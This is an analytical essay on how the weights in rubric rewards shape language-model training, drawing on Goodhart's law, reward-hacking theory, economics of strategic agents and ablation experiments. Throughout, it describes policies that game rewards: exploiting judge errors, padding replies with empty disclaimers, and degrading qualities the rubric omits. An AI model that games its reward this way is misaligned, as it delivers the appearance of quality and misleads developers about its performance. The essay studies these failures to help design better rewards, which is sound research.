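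El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that selection can also do harm. When the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among those selected. They estimate that if the measure correlates with the goal at 0.9, keeping less than the top 49% can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is 14%, and safely keeping only the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a case in which the error depends on the goal and strict selection drives the goal to its minimum.

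A wrong weight can't produce errors of this kind. If two sets of non-negative weights each sum to 1, the scores they give any response differ by at most 1. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case. They also tested two learned reward models and found the rewards mostly consistent with light tails.

A bounded score can still mislead if the judge makes rare, large mistakes. Suppose one response in 1,000 is otherwise average but tricks the judge into giving it full marks, while every other response gets a score equal to its true value, which is below full marks.

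| Size of pool | Chance that it contains a trick response | Expected true value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.74 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 0.00 |

The winner's value rises and then falls back to the average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that optimizing too hard against a learned reward model eventually hurts true performance, both when picking the best of several responses and in reinforcement learning. Better weights would not fix the example in the table, because the trick response gets full marks under any weights.

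### Dividing effort with diminishing returns

A policy that changes how it writes may have to do worse on one criterion to do better on another, because its replies have a maximum length and the penalty for drift limits how much its behavior can change. Suppose it divides one unit of effort among the criteria, with a share $e_j$ going to criterion $j$, and the true value is $\sum_j w_j \ln e_j$, where the weights add up to 1. Each doubling of effort on a criterion then adds the same amount of value, so returns diminish.

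1. Moving a little effort from criterion $i$ to criterion $j$ helps as long as $w_j/e_j$ is greater than $w_i/e_i$. At the best division these ratios are all equal, so $e_j = w_j$.
2. A policy trained with weights $v_j$, which also add up to 1, instead chooses $e_j = v_j$.
3. The loss is the difference in true value between the two divisions:

$$L = \sum_j w_j \ln w_j - \sum_j w_j \ln v_j = \sum_j w_j \ln \frac{w_j}{v_j}$$

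This loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true weights and the assumed ones, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Reducing all effort by a share $x$ changes the value by $\ln(1-x)$, so a loss of $L$ is equivalent to wasting a share $1 - e^{-L}$ of the effort.

For two criteria with true weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the losses are as follows.

| Assumed weights | Loss | Equivalent effort wasted |
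|---|---|---|
| 0.65 and 0.35 | 0.006 | 0.6% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.022 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.082 | 7.9% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.324 | 28% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.778 | 54% |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 1.462 | 77% |

Near the right weights, the loss is approximately $\frac{1}{2}\sum_j (w_j - v_j)^2/w_j$, so doubling a small error roughly quadruples the loss. The maximum is flat here because, when effort is divided nearly right, the last bit of effort is worth almost the same on every criterion, so moving a little from one criterion to another makes little difference. This does not depend on correlation between the criteria.

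The maximum is no longer flat when a valued criterion gets almost no weight. If the true weights are 0.7 and 0.3, equal weights are off by 0.2 and weights of 0.95 and 0.05 are off by 0.25, but the second pair causes four times the loss. The loss grows without limit as the smaller weight approaches zero.

Equal weights are risky when one criterion dominates. In the chest-pain rubric, suppose the referral deserves a weight of 20 and water and formatting deserve 1 each. The expert's weights of 5, 1 and 1 underweight the referral by a factor of four but still rank it first, and they waste the equivalent of 11% of the effort. Equal weights waste 52%.

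The unlimited loss depends on the logarithm, which makes a total lack of any criterion infinitely bad. If the value is $\sum_j w_j \sqrt{e_j}$ instead, the best division is proportional to the squared weights, and the share of value kept under assumed weights is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j v_j^2}}$$

With true weights of 0.7 and 0.3, equal weights keep 93% of the value, and ignoring the lesser criterion keeps 92%. The fraction kept equals the correlation $r$ between two weighted sums of uncorrelated standardized items, one using the true weights and one using the wrong weights. A policy with square-root returns therefore loses the same fraction of value as a developer picking from a pool in which the criteria are uncorrelated.

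Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, use a similar budget model with general diminishing returns. Their policy acts on a mixture of the reward's weights, with share $\lambda$, and the true weights, with share $1-\lambda$. A quality that the reward omits therefore keeps $1-\lambda$ of its true weight. If the rubric covers only the criterion with a true weight of 0.7, returns are logarithmic and $\lambda = 0.5$, the policy divides its effort 0.85 to 0.15 and wastes the equivalent of 7% of it. At $\lambda = 0.9$, the division is 0.97 to 0.03 and the waste is 37%. The loss from a missing criterion thus depends on how much good behavior the policy retains from earlier training.

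Wang and Huang also claim that a policy puts too much effort into a criterion exactly when its reward weight exceeds its true weight. With logarithmic returns, this holds if the two sets of weights add up to the same total. It can't hold in general, because if every reward weight were double the true weight, the policy would have to put too much effort into every criterion, which is impossible with a fixed budget.

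### Constant returns and weight per unit of cost

If returns don't diminish, a policy gains nothing by balancing its effort across criteria. It does best by putting all its effort into the criterion that adds the most weighted score per unit of effort, until that criterion's score can't rise any further, and then moving on to the next.

Suppose an answer about preventing back pain can explain up to 5 specific exercises, at 60 words each, and list up to 15 general tips, at 20 words each. An exercise is truly worth 4 points and a tip 1 point. Exercises therefore earn 6.7 points per 100 words and tips earn 5, so the best answer within a 300-word limit explains all 5 exercises and earns 20 points.

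Lowering the rubric's weight on each exercise from 4 points to 3.1 doesn't change the policy's answer, because exercises still bring 5.2 points per 100 words. At 2.9 points, exercises bring only 4.8 points per 100 words, so the policy lists all fifteen tips instead, and the true value drops to 15 points.

A wrong weight can abruptly change which criterion a policy pursues, but the loss is limited. The policy switches to a worse criterion only if the weights overstate that criterion's relative worth by at least the factor by which its true value per unit of cost falls short. An error of a factor $f$ in the ratio of two weights therefore loses at most a share $1 - 1/f$ of the value. A 10% error loses at most about 9%, and a fourfold error at most 75%. The maximum has a sharp corner instead of a flat top, and the loss can grow in proportion to the error rather than to its square.

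Tight length limits are what make this error costly.

| Length limit | Best answer | Answer when exercises get 2.9 points | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words | 5 exercises: 20 points | 15 tips: 15 points | 25% |
| 420 words | 5 exercises and 6 tips: 26 points | 15 tips and 2 exercises: 23 points | 12% |
| 600 words | everything: 35 points | everything: 35 points | 0% |

With enough room, a capable policy meets every criterion that has a positive weight, and the sizes of the weights stop mattering. This holds even when the criteria are uncorrelated, so decorrelation alone doesn't make a weight harmful. A wrong weight does harm only if a limit forces the policy to choose between criteria or if meeting them has a side effect that the rubric ignores. For example, the 600-word answer could be worse than the 300-word one if readers lose track of the exercises among fifteen tips.

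*Constructing Goodhart*, an online essay, explains when such limits begin to matter, using the example of a nail factory judged by the number of nails it makes. Buying more machines increases the number without making the nails worse, so the measure works well for that decision. Shrinking the mold also increases the number, but it makes the nails smaller. From a random starting point, this is as likely to help as to hurt, because the nails might be too big. But organizations tend to make the easy improvements early, and after that every gain on one measure makes another worse. A policy that starts out as a well-trained chatbot may also have used up its easy improvements.

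*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this geometrically. The possible behaviors form a region with flat sides, and each reward function is a direction through it. Moving in the direction of the proxy, the reward used in training, also raises the true reward as long as the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The true reward can start to fall only when the policy reaches a side whose outward perpendicular is closer to the proxy's direction than the true direction is. If the two directions are 8 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.99), only sides whose outward perpendiculars are within 8 degrees of the proxy's direction can cause a decline.

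### The worst case for a rubric

The loss from wrong weights has an upper limit for any costs, correlations and set of policies, provided only that the rubric includes every criterion that matters. Let the true weights and the rubric's weights each add up to 1. Let $c^*_j$ be how often the truly best policy meets criterion $j$, and $\hat{c}_j$ how often the policy with the highest rubric score does.

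1. The loss in true value is $\sum_j w_j (c^*_j - \hat{c}_j)$.
2. The second policy scores at least as high on the rubric, so $\sum_j v_j (c^*_j - \hat{c}_j)$ is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the loss can't make the result smaller, so the loss is at most $\sum_j (w_j - v_j)(c^*_j - \hat{c}_j)$.
3. No difference between two frequencies exceeds 1, so the loss is at most $\sum_j |w_j - v_j|$.

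If ten criteria should have weights of 1 to 10, optimizing with equal weights can lose up to 25 of the 55 points, or 45% of the full score. Replacing each weight with the middle of its PRBench label's range can lose up to 8 points, or 15%.

The second limit is attainable. Suppose a policy could give either of two replies. One meets the criteria worth 3, 6, 7 and 10 points, and the other meets those worth 1, 4, 5 and 8. Their true scores are 26 and 18, but both score 22 when the middle values of 2, 5.5 and 9 replace the true weights, so the rubric score doesn't favor the better reply. Scores under the two sets of weights correlate above 0.99 across ordinary correlated responses, but a high overall correlation doesn't rule out an error like this on a particular pair.

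The same reasoning applies to rewards in general. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that a policy's value under two reward functions differs by at most a constant times the distance between the functions. *STARC* (2023) defines a distance that gives both upper and lower bounds on the worst-case loss, so two rewards are close by this measure only if they rank policies similarly. Small errors in the weights therefore cause only small losses, even under the strongest optimization.

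### A valued quality with no criterion

If a rubric omits a valuable quality, a policy can lower that quality to any degree without losing points. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer who cares about several attributes of the world but can write a reward for only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but limited resources make it impossible to maximize them all, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.

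If the optimizer settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward is provably at its lowest possible value there. If one weren't, the optimizer could lower it a little further and raise the reward by using the freed resources to increase a rewarded attribute, so the state wouldn't be final. This holds for any reward that increases with the attributes it includes, so adjusting the weights of the remaining criteria can't prevent it.

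Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The best state has 5 of each, for a total of 20. Rewarding only the first two leads to 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, total value rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it began, whichever two attributes the designer rewards.

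The loss from omitting an attribute depends on how low that attribute can go. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two features, $x$ and $y$, whose sum is the true value. The features are constrained by $2^x + 2^y \leq 20$, and the reward counts only $x$.

| Lowest possible $y$ | Final $x$ | Final true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

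The best possible value is 6.64. As the floor drops from 0 to −100, the reward improves by only 0.07 while the true value falls by almost 100. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the condition for such losses to be unlimited. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse than any given level, and some missing attribute must have a low enough floor.

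Neth raises two objections to treating this as a general explanation of failure. First, with a floor of 0, optimizing the incomplete reward raises the value from 4 to 4.25 when the start is $x = y = 2$, but lowers it from 6 when the start is $x = y = 3$. Second, the condition excludes any true value with a lower limit, though omitting a feature can clearly do harm in such cases. Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some feature missing from the reward is now above its minimum, and that every state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If this condition holds, optimizing the incomplete reward will eventually make things worse than they were at the start.

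That condition seems plausible for a chatbot. A medical reply written with no regard for accuracy is worse than what an untrained model writes, however many criteria it meets, so a rubric with no accuracy check would be harmful if a policy optimized it completely. Real training stops before that point. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge, ratings for conciseness and factual correctness fell, but neither reached the bottom of the scale.

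The theorems apply to missing criteria rather than wrong weights. Neth distinguishes using $x + y$ because the true weights are unknown from leaving out $y$. Including a quality with too small a weight is much better than leaving it out. In the recommendation system example, a reward that weights the four attributes 4, 4, 1 and 1 would lead to a total of 17.1, compared with 14.1 for the incomplete reward and a best possible 20.

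Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose that the designer update the reward as the state changes, based on each attribute's sensitivity (its marginal value divided by its marginal cost). Sensitivity is the true weight per unit of cost from the back-pain example. If the optimizer doesn't waste resources, rewarding the most sensitive attributes is guaranteed to help for small enough steps. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute's sensitivity, and a designer who could do that would hardly need an incomplete reward.

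### Which weightings are safe against each other

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines two rewards as hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise one reward while lowering the other.

If all randomized policies are included, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's value is a weighted sum, which for a rubric adds up each criterion's weight times how often the policy meets that criterion. Suppose the true weights are 0.7 and 0.3, but training weights the criteria equally. A policy that meets the first criterion 10 percentage points less often and the second 15 points more often gains 0.025 in training and loses 0.025 in true value. Such a trade exists whenever the two sets of weights aren't proportional, if the policy can adjust the frequencies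 freely.

A wrong weight need not be exploitable, but it can be even when it ranks single replies correctly. The chest-pain rubric gives the referral 5 points and water and formatting 1 each, which ranks single replies in the same order as the right weights of 20, 1 and 1. A policy that always includes the referral and nothing else averages 5 points under the rubric and 20 under the right weights. A policy that includes the referral in 80% of its replies, and water and formatting in all of them, averages 6 under the rubric and 18 under the right weights. A policy could therefore raise its rubric score by including the referral less reliably, if doing so reliably were hard to combine with water and formatting.

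With a finite set of policies, there are always unhackable pairs of reward functions that don't rank the policies identically. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, counting them equally is safe, because any two rooms are worth more than any one. If the third room is worth 3, counting them equally is hackable, because the first two together are worth only 2.5.

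The same test applies to replies that either meet or miss each criterion. Equal weights are safe only if, for every $k$, the smallest $k+1$ true weights add up to at least as much as the largest $k$. If half of a rubric's 12 criteria deserve one weight and the other half a higher one, the higher weight can be at most 1.2 times the lower. On ProfBench's scale, one critical criterion worth 4 points and two additional ones worth 1 point each violate the condition.

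Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, because it counts reversals that no training run would find and reversals too small to matter. They also stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) discusses a less demanding definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it does worse than the reference policy on the true reward.

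By that standard, the same weights can be safe for one starting policy and harmful for another, and a crude rubric can do more harm to a policy that starts out better. In the effort example with logarithmic returns and true weights of 0.7 and 0.3, training on equal weights leads to an even division of effort and a loss of 0.082. Training therefore improves a policy that starts with a division of 0.3 to 0.7, where the loss is 0.339, but worsens one that starts with 0.6 to 0.4, where the loss is only 0.022.

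### The same mistake under different conditions

Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, but the rubric gives one four times the weight of the other, or leaves the other out. For each situation, the table shows the share of the possible gain or value lost, except in the row for logarithmic returns, which shows the equivalent share of effort wasted.

| Situation | Weights of 4 and 1 | Weights of 1 and 0 |
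|---|---|---|
| Picking from a pool, qualities correlate at 0.5 | 6% | 13% |
| Picking from a pool, uncorrelated | 14% | 29% |
| Picking from a pool, correlate at −0.5 | 31% | 50% |
| Dividing effort, square-root returns | 14% | 29% |
| Dividing effort, logarithmic returns | 20% | 100% |
| Dividing effort, constant returns, equal costs | 0% | 0% |
| Dividing effort, constant returns, favored quality costs 3.9 times as much | 74% | 74% |

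The third premise is therefore too simple. When the correlation falls from 0.5 to zero, the loss from a fourfold weight error rises from 6% to 14%, which is noticeable but far from disastrous. With constant returns, the same error loses either nothing or three-quarters of the value, depending only on how hard each criterion is to improve. That difficulty also determines which criteria a policy improves first, which may be why easy-to-add disclaimers improved more than specific statements in Mahmoud and colleagues' results, although they carried far less weight.

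An expert who rates importance on a scale from 1 to 10 usually isn't thinking about how hard each criterion is to meet. Even if the weights reflect each criterion's value correctly, training could favor the easier ones when there isn't room to meet them all. That is correct if the rubric is also complete, since the easier criteria offer the most value for the effort. It becomes a problem when the weights overstate the value of an easy criterion, or when the policy gives up something that no criterion covers.

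## Scoring people who respond to the weights

Economists have studied the same problem in scores for people, asking which weights a designer should choose when those people will respond to them. Someone who wants a better credit score can spread the same spending over more cards, which lowers the share of each credit limit in use without making default any less likely. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) mentions hospitals that admit healthier patients to improve their scorecards and law schools that hire their own graduates to rise in the rankings. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a case from Colombia, where manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned the rule that decided who qualified for a social program.

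Weights fitted to past data don't account for how people will respond to them. A feature may predict well among people who had no reason to change it. A regression then gives it a large weight, which gives people a reason to change it.

### One feature

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work this out for a single measure, such as a test score.

1. Each person has a natural level $\eta$, the value the measure would take if nobody used it for a decision. The designer wants to estimate $\eta$. Each person also has a gaming ability $\gamma$, which is how easily they can push the measure up.
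2. The designer announces a rule $y = b_0 + bx$, where $x$ is the observed measure and $b$ its weight. Everyone wants a high $y$.
3. Raising the measure from $\eta$ to $x$ costs a person $(x-\eta)^2/(2m\gamma)$, where $m$ is how manipulable the measure is for everyone. One more unit of $x$ brings in $b$ and costs $(x-\eta)/(m\gamma)$. People stop where the two are equal, at $x = \eta + mb\gamma$, so the response is proportional to the weight and to the person's gaming ability.
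4. A high $x$ can now come from a high natural level or from a talent for gaming. If the two are uncorrelated and the designer picks the best $b_0$, the expected squared error is

$$(1-b)^2\sigma_\eta^2 + m^2 b^4 \sigma_\gamma^2$$

The first term is the loss from using the measure too little, and the second is the noise that gaming adds. Setting $m$ and both variances to 1 gives the following errors.

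| Rule | Weight $b$ | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the measure | 0 | 1.00 |
| Best weight if nobody responded | 1 | 1.00 |
| Refit to new data until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Best weight given the response | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The weight that is best for passive data is no better than ignoring the measure. Refitting removes most of the error but stops at 0.68, which is too high. At that weight the rule exactly fits the data it generates, so lowering the weight a little barely worsens the fit and noticeably reduces gaming. The designer then has to keep to the lower weight, because with $b$ at 0.59 a regression on the new data would give 0.74, and following it would cause more gaming.

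The maximum is fairly flat here too. Any weight from 0.5 to 0.7 keeps the error at 0.33 or less.

The result depends on people differing in gaming ability. If everyone had the same $\gamma$, everyone would raise the measure by the same amount, the designer could subtract that amount, and a weight of 1 would be best. Frankel and Kartik note that information can still be lost if the measure has an upper limit that many people reach, such as full marks on a test.

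The best weight can also be higher than the one refitting settles on. This happens if gaming ability counts for more than 38% of what the designer wants to predict (in the example with $m = 1$), and it can happen if the designer values the effort that people put in. *Manipulable Data, Goodhart's Law, and Credit Risk Prediction* (Gamba and Hennesy) finds another exception, for borrowers who can only choose whether to inflate a figure by a fixed amount. When the figure is a strong predictor of repayment, a lender can do best by exaggerating its weight until every borrower inflates the figure, then subtracting the common amount. This works because the inflated figures still differ from one another, unlike the marks on a saturated yes-or-no criterion.

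### Several features

Ball extends the model to several features, and each person has a natural level and a gaming ability for each one. People again move each feature in proportion to its weight. The designer can now shift weight between features as well as reduce it.

Take two features that each equal a person's true quality plus an independent error, with quality and errors all having variance 1. If $s_j$ is the standard deviation of gaming ability on feature $j$, and all these quantities are uncorrelated, the expected squared error is

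$$(1-b_1-b_2)^2 + b_1^2 + b_2^2 + s_1^2 b_1^4 + s_2^2 b_2^4$$

Fitting the weights to people who don't respond to them gives each feature a weight of 1/3. The table keeps $s_1$ at 1 and lets gaming ability on the second feature vary more.

| $s_2$ | Best weights | Error with weights of 1/3 | Error with best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 and 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.33 and 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
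| 10 | 0.38 and 0.12 | 1.58 | 0.45 |

When gaming ability varies twice as much on one feature as on the other, correcting the weights reduces the error by only about 5%. When it varies ten times as much, the uncorrected weights do worse than ignoring both features, which would give an error of 1. Even then the second feature is worth keeping, because dropping it raises the error from 0.45 to 0.54.

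These weights are for a designer who can commit to a rule. A lender who sees every feature may be tempted to return to the weights that best fit the current data. Ball shows that an intermediary can limit this temptation by showing the lender only a total score that gives some features more weight than the data justify and others less. A developer who fixes a rubric before training is closer to the designer who can commit.

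### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They built an app that recorded how people used their phones, imitating the apps that lenders in Kenya use to score borrowers. The experiment had three stages.

The researchers first recorded phone use in weeks without incentives and used it to fit rules predicting each person's income, intelligence test score and overall phone activity, which they knew from surveys and the phone data. They then paid randomly chosen people to change one behavior, for instance 3 shillings for each text sent, up to 250 shillings. From the responses, they estimated how much each behavior costs to change, and outgoing calls came out about 17 times as costly as outgoing texts. They also estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it 2.5 times as easy to change their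 behavior as someone at the 10th.

Finally, they offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whom the app classified as, say, high earners. Some people faced a standard rule, fitted as though nobody would respond, and others faced a rule that took the estimated costs into account. Within each group, some people saw the rule and others did not. For income, the second rule gave outgoing calls 13% less weight than the standard rule did, and gave outgoing texts 73% less.

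The table shows the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) in dollars, for all three targets together. The average payout was about $3.

| | Standard rule | Rule that anticipates gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Incentive, rule hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Incentive, rule disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

The rule that anticipates gaming did slightly worse than the standard rule when nobody had a reason to respond, and 13% better when people could see the rule. Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23%. For their own rule, Björkegren and colleagues report that transparency raises error by 8%, comparing the disclosed rule with the hidden standard rule. Compared with the hidden version of the same rule, the increase is 13%.

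The treatment groups were small, with 216 to 252 weekly observations in each cell of the last two rows. At the start, three phone behaviors explained about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% in intelligence, compared with 62% in phone activity. People who saw the income rule made more calls and sent fewer texts, which the rule rewarded, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that people respond to payment for a single behavior is much stronger. One extra cent per text produced about 25 more texts a week.

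Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers, local staff and online workers, to predict how much Kenyans would change each behavior when paid. Their predictions implied costs of changing behavior that were too low, but that correlated 0.75 with the estimated costs. Rubric writers might likewise be able to judge how easily a policy could fake a criterion, and could record that separately from the criterion's importance.

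### Points for family doctors

Britain has run a larger test of points set by experts. Since 2004 the Quality and Outcomes Framework has paid general practices for points they earn by meeting standards of care. The first version had 146 indicators worth 1,050 points. Negotiators for the government and the doctors' union set the points with advice from academics. Practices in England earned about 91% of the available points in the first year.

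The points did not follow expected health benefits. Fleetcroft, Steel and colleagues (2012), in *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain in the pay for performance scheme for UK primary care*, found usable evidence of benefit for 28 indicators, which accounted for 41% of the payments. Neither the payment for treating an additional 1% of patients nor the full payment was significantly related to the lives or healthy years the care would be expected to save. With only 28 indicators, they could have missed a weak relationship but would have seen a strong one.

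Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2011), in *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities*, followed 23 rewarded and 19 unrewarded activities in 148 practices from 2000 to 2007. In the scheme's first year, 22 of the 23 rewarded activities improved faster than before. They then leveled off, and by the third year 14 were still above the level that earlier trends predicted. The unrewarded activities showed no overall change in the first year but were below their predicted level by the third.

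This resembles the earlier result about valued qualities with no criterion, but the effect is much milder. Care that earned no points suffered but did not fall to its lowest possible level. The comparison assumes that the earlier improvements would have continued at the same pace, and they might have slowed anyway.

The care that the scheme rewarded improved even though the points were poorly matched to health benefits. We can't tell from the scheme's records how much more the same money would have improved health with better weights, because every practice worked under the same point values.

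### From doctors and borrowers to a policy

The economic models treat any change people make in response to the weights as wasted effort. For example, opening a new credit card doesn't make a borrower more likely to repay. But many rubric criteria are part of what makes an answer good. If a higher weight leads a policy to recommend emergency care for chest pain more often, the weight has worked as the developer intended. The advice to reduce weights on easily changed features therefore applies to criteria that are only signs of quality, such as formatting or length, and to criteria that a shallow answer can meet.

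Differences in gaming ability also matter less in training than in lending. A lender compares thousands of borrowers, some much better at gaming than others, while training compares responses from a single policy. When only some responses contain an empty disclaimer, they score higher without being better, as borrowers who game their scores do. Once every response contains one, it cancels out like any saturated criterion. But the lender is trying to measure people accurately, whereas the developer will release the policy. The finished model will still add empty disclaimers, even though they no longer distort the ranking.

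People also respond to weights differently from an optimized policy. In Frankel and Kartik's model, halving a weight halves the gaming. For a policy under the ideal drift penalty described earlier, adding a criterion with weight $w$ multiplies the odds that a response meets it by $e^{w/\beta}$, if the criterion is independent of the rest of the score. Suppose the starting policy writes a disclaimer in 10% of its responses. The share rises to 45% when $w$ is twice the penalty strength $\beta$, 86% when it is four times and 99.7% when it is eight times. Halving the weight from eight to four times $\beta$ therefore lowers the share by only 14 percentage points, while halving it again lowers the share by 41. How much a smaller weight discourages gaming depends on the starting share and on the size of the weight relative to $\beta$.

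The remedy in the one-feature model is to lower all the weights together, but this has no effect under GRPO, which cancels any rescaling of the rewards. The equivalent there is a stronger penalty for drift or a shorter training run. Ball's remedy of moving weight from one feature to another carries over, because GRPO preserves the weights' proportions.

Doctors have limited hours and must repeat the effort for each patient, whereas a policy that has learned to add a disclaimer can add it to the next thousand responses without further training, though room in each response is limited. General practice also reached its plateau after about a year, while Mahmoud and colleagues' policy with the weak judge kept gaining mistaken credit through hundreds of steps. Results from people may therefore understate how far a policy will go on a criterion that is easy to fake.

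The method used in Kenya could transfer better than the numbers it produced. A developer could reward a policy for one criterion at a time in short training runs, record how quickly the score on that criterion rises, and check whether a reference evaluation rises too. Wang and colleagues came close to this in the runs where they gave a bonus for one irrelevant feature. A criterion whose score rises quickly while quality stays the same would be a candidate for a lower weight, however important it is, because in the budget model weight per unit of cost determines what the policy pursues.

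### Hiding the weights

An alternative to finding better weights is to keep the weights secret. Secrecy helped the standard rule in the Kenyan experiment. People who were told only to use their phones like a high earner tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the opposite of what the rule rewarded, although these changes were also within the noise.

Björkegren and colleagues describe the usual practice in industry as keeping the rule secret and refitting it from time to time. They simulated refitting in a case chosen to show how standard methods fail, with three behaviors, one of them highly predictive and easy to fake. The standard rule had a squared error of 0.27 when nobody responded to the weights and 3,961 when people did. One refit reduced the error to 626, and a second reduced it to 8. After 1,000 refits it was 1.96, about the same as the 1.94 of a rule designed to anticipate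 gaming. When the designer refitted on only the latest data, the rule alternated between high and low weights on the easily faked behavior and never settled.

People can also work out a hidden rule. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2021) models people who run a regression on their peers' features and scores. They recover the part of the rule that concerns features on which their peers differ. If nobody in a neighborhood has a mortgage, for instance, its residents can't learn how a mortgage affects a credit score. Different groups therefore learn different things about the same rule. Secrecy can also hinder people who want to improve genuinely, such as by paying down debt.

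*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) lists secrecy as a defence, alongside randomizing the measure and choosing it after the fact. Manheim warns that secrecy undermines trust and the perception of fairness, and that the law may require transparency.

A policy isn't owed this kind of fairness, but keeping the rubric secret works even less well against it. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy never saw the rubrics, yet each medical training run gave it about a million scored responses to learn from. Training uses the reward to change the policy, so the weights can't stay hidden from it and still have an effect. Drawing the weights at random for each response would not help much either. Because the score is a weighted sum, the expected reward for any response is the reward it would get under the average weights.

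The weights of criteria that no sampled response meets do stay hidden, as in Bechavod and colleagues' neighborhoods. These are the wrong weights to hide, because in *RuACT* the policy could usually meet such criteria once the prompt stated them.

Manheim's third defence is to choose the measure afterwards. A workable counterpart is a reference evaluation with criteria that the training reward never included. Developers can use it to detect that a policy has exploited the rubric, as long as they don't also use it to choose among training runs. Picking the best of many runs by that evaluation would be selecting on its total score, with the effects described earlier.

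## Experiments that change the weights of a rubric reward

To test directly whether weights matter in training, researchers train the same model several times on the same criteria, change only the weights, and compare the resulting models. They have run such tests on rubric rewards since 2025, mostly as side checks in papers about other methods. The weights made little difference in three tests, but in a fourth they made a difference nearly as large as the benefit of the rubric training itself.

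Experiments on misweighted rewards predate rubric rewards. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents in simulated environments on rewards that differed from the true one. Some of these rewards were misweighted, meaning they had the right terms in the wrong proportions. For example, a traffic controller might get the right credit for short commutes but too small a penalty for hard acceleration. Across the kinds of wrong reward tested, more capable agents often earned a higher training reward and a lower true reward than weaker agents. In some cases the true reward dropped abruptly once capability passed a threshold.

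Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied language models trained on sums of several learned rewards. They found that the correlation between the rewards strongly affects the point at which further optimization starts to make responses worse. A stopping point that is safe for one reward alone may therefore be wrong once a second reward is added.

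### Tests that found little difference

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. A language model had written the rubrics using reference answers. The trained model scored 37.2% with an importance label on each criterion and 38.8% without the labels. Training on only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, so removing criteria hurt performance while removing the weights did not.

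The 1.6-point gap is probably noise. The paper gives no error bars for it, but a separate comparison reports 35.9% on the same test conversations for rubrics from the same generator, also written with reference answers. So two runs that seem to differ at most in how the judge combined the criteria were 1.3 points apart. In that separate comparison, training on the physicians' own HealthBench rubrics gave 34.8%, so having experts write the whole rubric made no clear difference either.

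In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents, models that act through tools such as file systems and web searches, with a reward that has four dimensions: safe choice of tools, safe tool inputs, a safe final reply, and helpfulness. In one version, the language model that wrote the rubric also chose the weights for each task. In the other, the weights were fixed and depended only on whether the request was harmful, sensitive or benign. For harmful requests, the fixed weights were 3.0 for the choice of tools, 2.5 for the final reply, 0.5 for tool inputs and 0 for helpfulness.

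Across three models, the fixed weights scored 0.1 to 3.0 points higher on safety, and between 1.0 point lower and 0.8 points higher on using tools correctly. The paper says this comparison guided the choice of the fixed weights, so it may slightly overstate their performance. Removing a whole dimension had larger effects. Removing the criteria on the final reply lowered safety by 12.0 points, and removing those on tool choice lowered it by 5.7. Removing the criteria on tool inputs raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered correct tool use by 3.8.

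*Think-with-Rubrics* (Yu, Xu et al., 2026) trained a model to write its own rubric for a request before answering it. The reward measures how well the answer meets that rubric and a reference rubric. Each rubric contains hard rules, such as a required format, and principles, such as completeness. With rules weighted twice as heavily as principles, an 8-billion-parameter model followed every instruction in 65.61% of the prompts in the IFEval benchmark and 24.83% of those in IFBench. With equal weights, the figures were 64.70% and 24.49%. IFEval has 541 prompts and IFBench has 294, so the two differences total about six prompts.

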